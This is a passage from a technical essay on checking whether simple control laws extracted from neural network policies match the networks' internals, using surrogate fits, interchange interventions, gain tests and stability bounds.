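With the doubled mass, each action changes the velocity by half as much, so the network's running sum of its actions is twice the true velocity and the effective damping gain is 1.0. Refitting the law would hide this, because u = −0.2p − 1.0v fits the new recordings perfectly. The push never enters the sum, so the network's velocity estimate stays wrong for the rest of the run. Adding noise to the velocity reading would change the actions of a network that uses that reading, but not those of the network that sums its actions.

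A failed prediction shows where the law stops applying, and often suggests which variable the network really uses.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how a surrogate's fidelity changes outside the range it was fitted on, using price-prediction networks rather than control policies. He trained a network on Californian homes from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions in that range, 29% for the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes, and about 65% for the 10% with the highest. In the highest-income group, however, the network's own accuracy had changed, and the surrogate predicted the true prices better than the network did, although it had been clearly worse in the middle range.

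On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the surrogate scored 0.67, the network 0.87 and a linear model trained directly on the costs 0.78. A surrogate can therefore match the network closely and still fail to capture what makes the network good at its task. The gap is suspiciously large, though. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data used to score them, a linear correction could remove about 85% of the network's remaining squared error, which is implausible for a reasonably trained network. Differences in fitting or in the data split probably explain part of the gap.

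### Swapping values inside the network

The claim about internal steps requires changing something inside the network. An intervention sets one internal variable to a chosen value and lets everything that depends on it recompute. The most common kind is the interchange intervention, which takes the new value from another run of the same network. To test whether some group of hidden units stands for velocity, the researcher

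1. chooses a base input, say p = 1 and v = 0, and a source input, say p = −1 and v = 0.4
2. runs the network on the source and records the activity of those units
3. runs the network on the base, but replaces the units' activity with the recorded values
4. makes the same swap in the law, taking position from the base and velocity from the source
5. compares the two actions

The law gives −0.2 for the base and −0.2 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4 after the swap. If the network's action also moves from −0.2 to −0.4, this supports the match between these units and velocity. If the action changes by some other amount, the units may also contain information about position, or the network may not use them the way the law uses velocity.

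The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to carry out a given computation. Let τ translate states of the network into values of the simple model's variables, and let ω translate each intervention i on the network into one on the simple model. The simple model abstracts the network if

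τ(network after i) = simple model after ω(i)

for every intervention the researcher allows. The two then agree about what would happen under each intervention as well as about what normally happens.

One of their examples shows why interventions are informative. A small circuit with four on-off inputs computes whether the first two are equal, then whether the last two are equal, and finally whether these two answers agree. A second circuit also computes whether the first two inputs are equal, but determines its output directly from all four inputs. The circuits give the same output for all 16 input combinations. Flipping the intermediate answer about the first two inputs reverses the output of the first circuit but doesn't change the output of the second.

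In practice the match is rarely perfect. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. The score depends on the choice of swaps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the score equals ordinary input-output accuracy if the base and source are always the same input, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. For a control law, the base and source in most pairs should differ clearly in the variable under test.

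The translation between network and law matters even more. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) searches for directions in the hidden state instead of single units, because a network can spread one variable over many units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under mild assumptions, every network can be mapped onto every algorithm if the translation may be any invertible function, however complicated. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language task with randomly initialised models that could not do the task, so the accuracy came from the translation rather than the network. The researcher should therefore use a simple translation, normally a linear one, and run the same search on an untrained network for comparison.

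### Testing a gain

Control laws allow a finer test than a count of matching outputs, because a gain predicts the size of the change. Let d be the direction in which the hidden state h moves when velocity rises by 1 and position stays the same. The researcher edits the hidden state to

h′ = h + δ·d

and checks that the action changes by −0.5δ. Repeating this for several values of δ, positive and negative, gives a line whose slope should equal the law's gain. A bend in the line indicates saturation. Edits of the same length in random directions show how much any disturbance of the memory would change the action.

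The test can be uninformative, however, when the action is a weighted sum of the hidden units, as in many recurrent networks. If the researcher finds d by regressing the hidden units on position and velocity, on the same recordings used to fit the law, the immediate change in action automatically equals the law's gain, because regressing a weighted sum gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the regressions. The researcher therefore has to run the network onward from the edited memory and look at the later actions. These should resemble the actions in a run where the mass actually had the higher velocity, until new readings correct the estimate.

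*Compact but Moving* (2026) sets a similar standard for a world model, a network that predicts how a scene develops but does not choose actions. It builds on earlier work by Liu and Chen, who edited the hidden state once to set a new velocity and found that this redirected the next 12 predicted steps. The edit needed only four directions, which were enough to influence the network's dynamics but did not form a complete state with its own dynamics.

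An edit should also leave the rest of the hidden state alone. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does this for robot policies by encoding the hidden state as a list of features z, changing the chosen features to get z′, and adding only the decoded difference:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Whatever the features fail to capture then stays in place.

The closest published analogue of the gain test is *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026). It examines a network that predicts a radar signal from recordings of a walking person. According to the Doppler law, the frequency shift is 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ the wavelength. Chen and colleagues multiplied this speed by factors α between about −1.16 and 1.16, the range the radar can resolve, and left sideways motion unchanged. For each α they computed the slope of the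 network's new output against its old one, which the law puts at α. Their score is

1 − Σ(slope of network − slope of law)² / Σ(slope of law − mean slope of law)²

with the sums running over the values of α. They then copied internal activity from runs with altered speed into runs with the original speed. Half of the network's 18 components were enough to recover 91% of its agreement with the law. The network was not a controller, and physics supplied the law instead of a fit. But the procedure would carry over to a policy: scale the velocity, check the slope, then find the components that produce it.

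A successful decoder is no substitute for these tests. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in a language model's activity that separated prompts about settled gains and losses from prompts about ones still open. Pushing the activity either way along this direction did not change the model's median bet, so there was no sign that the model used the direction when betting.

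### Keeping and randomising hidden directions

Li and colleagues tested whether a recurrent policy uses the hidden-state directions that their analysis had identified. The agent navigated mazes of 10 by 10 cells while seeing only the 3 by 3 cells around it. It kept its memory between episodes, so it could explore at first and then repeat a good route. Once it was repeating a route, its hidden state followed a closed loop. Li and colleagues compared many such loops with the corresponding routes and ranked the hidden-state directions by how strongly each correlated with the route.

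They then took the hidden state of an agent that had already settled on a good route and copied it into an agent at the start of an episode, either whole or with some directions randomised. They measured how long this second agent took to settle on the route.

| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete state from a settled agent | About 50 steps |
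| Top-ranked directions kept, all others randomised | About 50 steps |
| Top-ranked directions randomised, all others kept | About 250 steps |

This is much better evidence than correlation. Randomising the top directions returned the agent to ordinary exploration instead of disabling it, so the noise probably removed its knowledge of the route without damaging the rest of the policy. Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining directions are causally irrelevant to the task. The peaks of four histograms don't establish that, since the other directions could still affect individual actions or slower runs. They also tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze.

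The experiment identifies where the network keeps route information, but it does not test a law. Nobody fitted a formula to the agent's actions, and the interventions erased directions instead of shifting them by a known amount. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses a similarly coarse method on a walking robot's policy, setting parts of the input or memory to zero at 252 recorded states and measuring the largest change in any action. Such tests take little compute and can show that a law needs memory, but they cannot determine its gain.

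### Estimates that steer a network

Two studies by the same researcher examine how good an internal estimate has to be for steering a network. Both treat the network as the system under control, with a controller that changes its internal activity, so neither extracts a policy from it.

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) trained a small transformer on symbols from two independent random processes with hidden states. For such processes, one can calculate the exact probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and judge any estimate read from the network against this exact posterior. Erramilli gave ten estimates of one process's state to the same controller, which pushed the network's activity towards a set value. Worse estimates tended to produce worse control, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

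In one exception, a linear probe that reads the estimate from the network's activity sometimes controlled slightly better than the exact posterior. Erramilli attributes this to the controller editing the state the network represents, which can differ from the true state. For the same reason, an extracted law may work better when it reads the network's estimate instead of the true state, as in LQG control.

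Good control can also hide side effects. In another test, Erramilli deliberately mixed information about both processes into the estimate and the direction of the edits. The squared error on the target fell from 25.0 to 4.8, close to the 3.6 with the exact target alone, but the state of the unrelated process moved about twice as much (0.079 compared with 0.037). Someone who looked only at the target would have concluded that the intended mechanism worked.

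*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) shows why control can succeed with a partly wrong estimate. If the target and the estimate are both linear functions of the network's activity plus an offset, they need to agree only at the starting state and along the directions the edits can reach. A wrong coefficient in any other direction goes undetected because it doesn't affect control.

When a controller repeatedly edits along one direction, the true error after T steps is

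e = κ^T·ê₀ − m₀ − μ·(1 − κ^T)·ê₀

Here ê₀ is the initial estimated error, κ is the factor by which the estimated error shrinks per step, and m₀ is the target's initial value minus the estimate's. μ is how much more strongly, in relative terms, the target responds to an edit than the estimate does. With ê₀ = 1, m₀ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, the estimated error goes to zero while the target ends up 0.3 past the desired value. In 12 small transformers, where the formula holds only approximately, its predictions had a correlation of 0.952 with the actual final errors.

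Steering can therefore confirm an internal estimate only along the directions the researcher edits. To support a law with gains on position and velocity, the researcher has to edit the network's estimate of each one separately.

### How much explanation is enough

Some researchers would skip the internal tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judges its methods by results on practical tasks. In its view, significant impact does not require near-complete understanding. This argument is strong for control laws. An engineer who replaces the network with the law no longer depends on the network's internal computation. An operator who wants to know how the system reacts to a gust or a heavier load needs accurate predictions, and tests in changed environments check those directly. Internal tests are also laborious,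 and a poorly chosen translation can make them meaningless.

On the opposing view, a law that has not been tested against the network's internals is only a good imitation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes the reasoning a network might use from the reasoning it does use, and holds that interventions are needed to establish the latter. For example, the law for the network that sums its actions fit the recordings perfectly but included a sensor the network never used. Anyone who relied on that law to decide which sensor to protect would have protected the wrong one.

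The disagreement is mostly about what the law will be used for. Behavioural tests are enough for replacing the network or forecasting its behaviour within a range that can be tested, but not for editing the network, predicting what happens when part of it fails, or stating which signals it relies on. Tests in changed environments provide some of the missing evidence, and a single push would have been enough in the example with the two networks. But no number of these tests can establish whether a network computes a desired velocity as an intermediate step in producing its action.

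### When a stability proof carries over to the network

One strong conclusion about the network needs no knowledge of its internal steps. If a researcher has proved that the law keeps the system stable, the proof can also cover the network, provided that the two differ little enough over all relevant states. Write N(x) for the network's action and L(x) for the law's. With the network in control, the system behaves exactly as if the law were in control and something added the disturbance

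e(x) = N(x) − L(x)

to every action. If the law tolerates all disturbances up to a certain size, and e(x) never exceeds that size, the network is safe too.

To calculate the tolerance for the mass under u = −0.2p − 0.5v, one can add up the absolute effects of a unit disturbance on all later positions, which gives about 9.3. If the network's action always stays within 0.05 of the law's, this difference can shift the position by at most 0.46 and, by a similar calculation, the velocity by at most 0.22. A mass that starts at rest within 1 of the target then stays within 1.5 of it, never moves faster than about 0.53, and eventually comes within 0.46 of the target. The researcher therefore has to check the difference only for positions within 1.5 of the target and speeds up to 0.53.

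This guarantees only that the mass ends up near the target. A constant difference of 0.05 would leave it 0.25 away. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) proves more generally that the system converges exponentially fast to a neighbourhood of the target. The mass reaches the target itself only if the difference shrinks as the mass approaches. In this example, keeping the difference within 10% of the distance from the target is enough.

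Most of this literature covers the reverse of extraction, in which engineers prove that a controller, usually an MPC, is robust and then train a network to imitate it. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) trains the network until its error is within a preset bound that the MPC can tolerate, and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. The same argument applies to an extracted law because it depends only on the size of the difference between the two controllers. However, the network is already fixed and the extracted law is deliberately simple, so the difference may be too large. The researcher can then add terms to the law or prove stability over a smaller region.

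The bound must cover the worst case. A high R² is not enough because it is an average, and neither is the largest difference in the recordings, because a larger one may lie between the recorded states. For networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) computes the worst case by solving an optimisation problem over the entire region. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) explains that an error above the limit prevents convergence only if it also occurs at the most damaging place, which is unlikely in practice. The resulting condition is therefore cautious, and a network that fails it may still be stable, like some of the laws that the controller-replacement criterion rejects.

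The check is harder for a recurrent network because its action also depends on its memory, so the bound has to hold for every combination of physical state and memory that can occur. For example, the network that sums its actions agrees with the law exactly while its sum is correct. After a push of 0.1, its action is off by 0.05 at every later step, and each further push in the same direction adds to the error. No fixed bound on the error holds unless the total effect of the pushes is limited.
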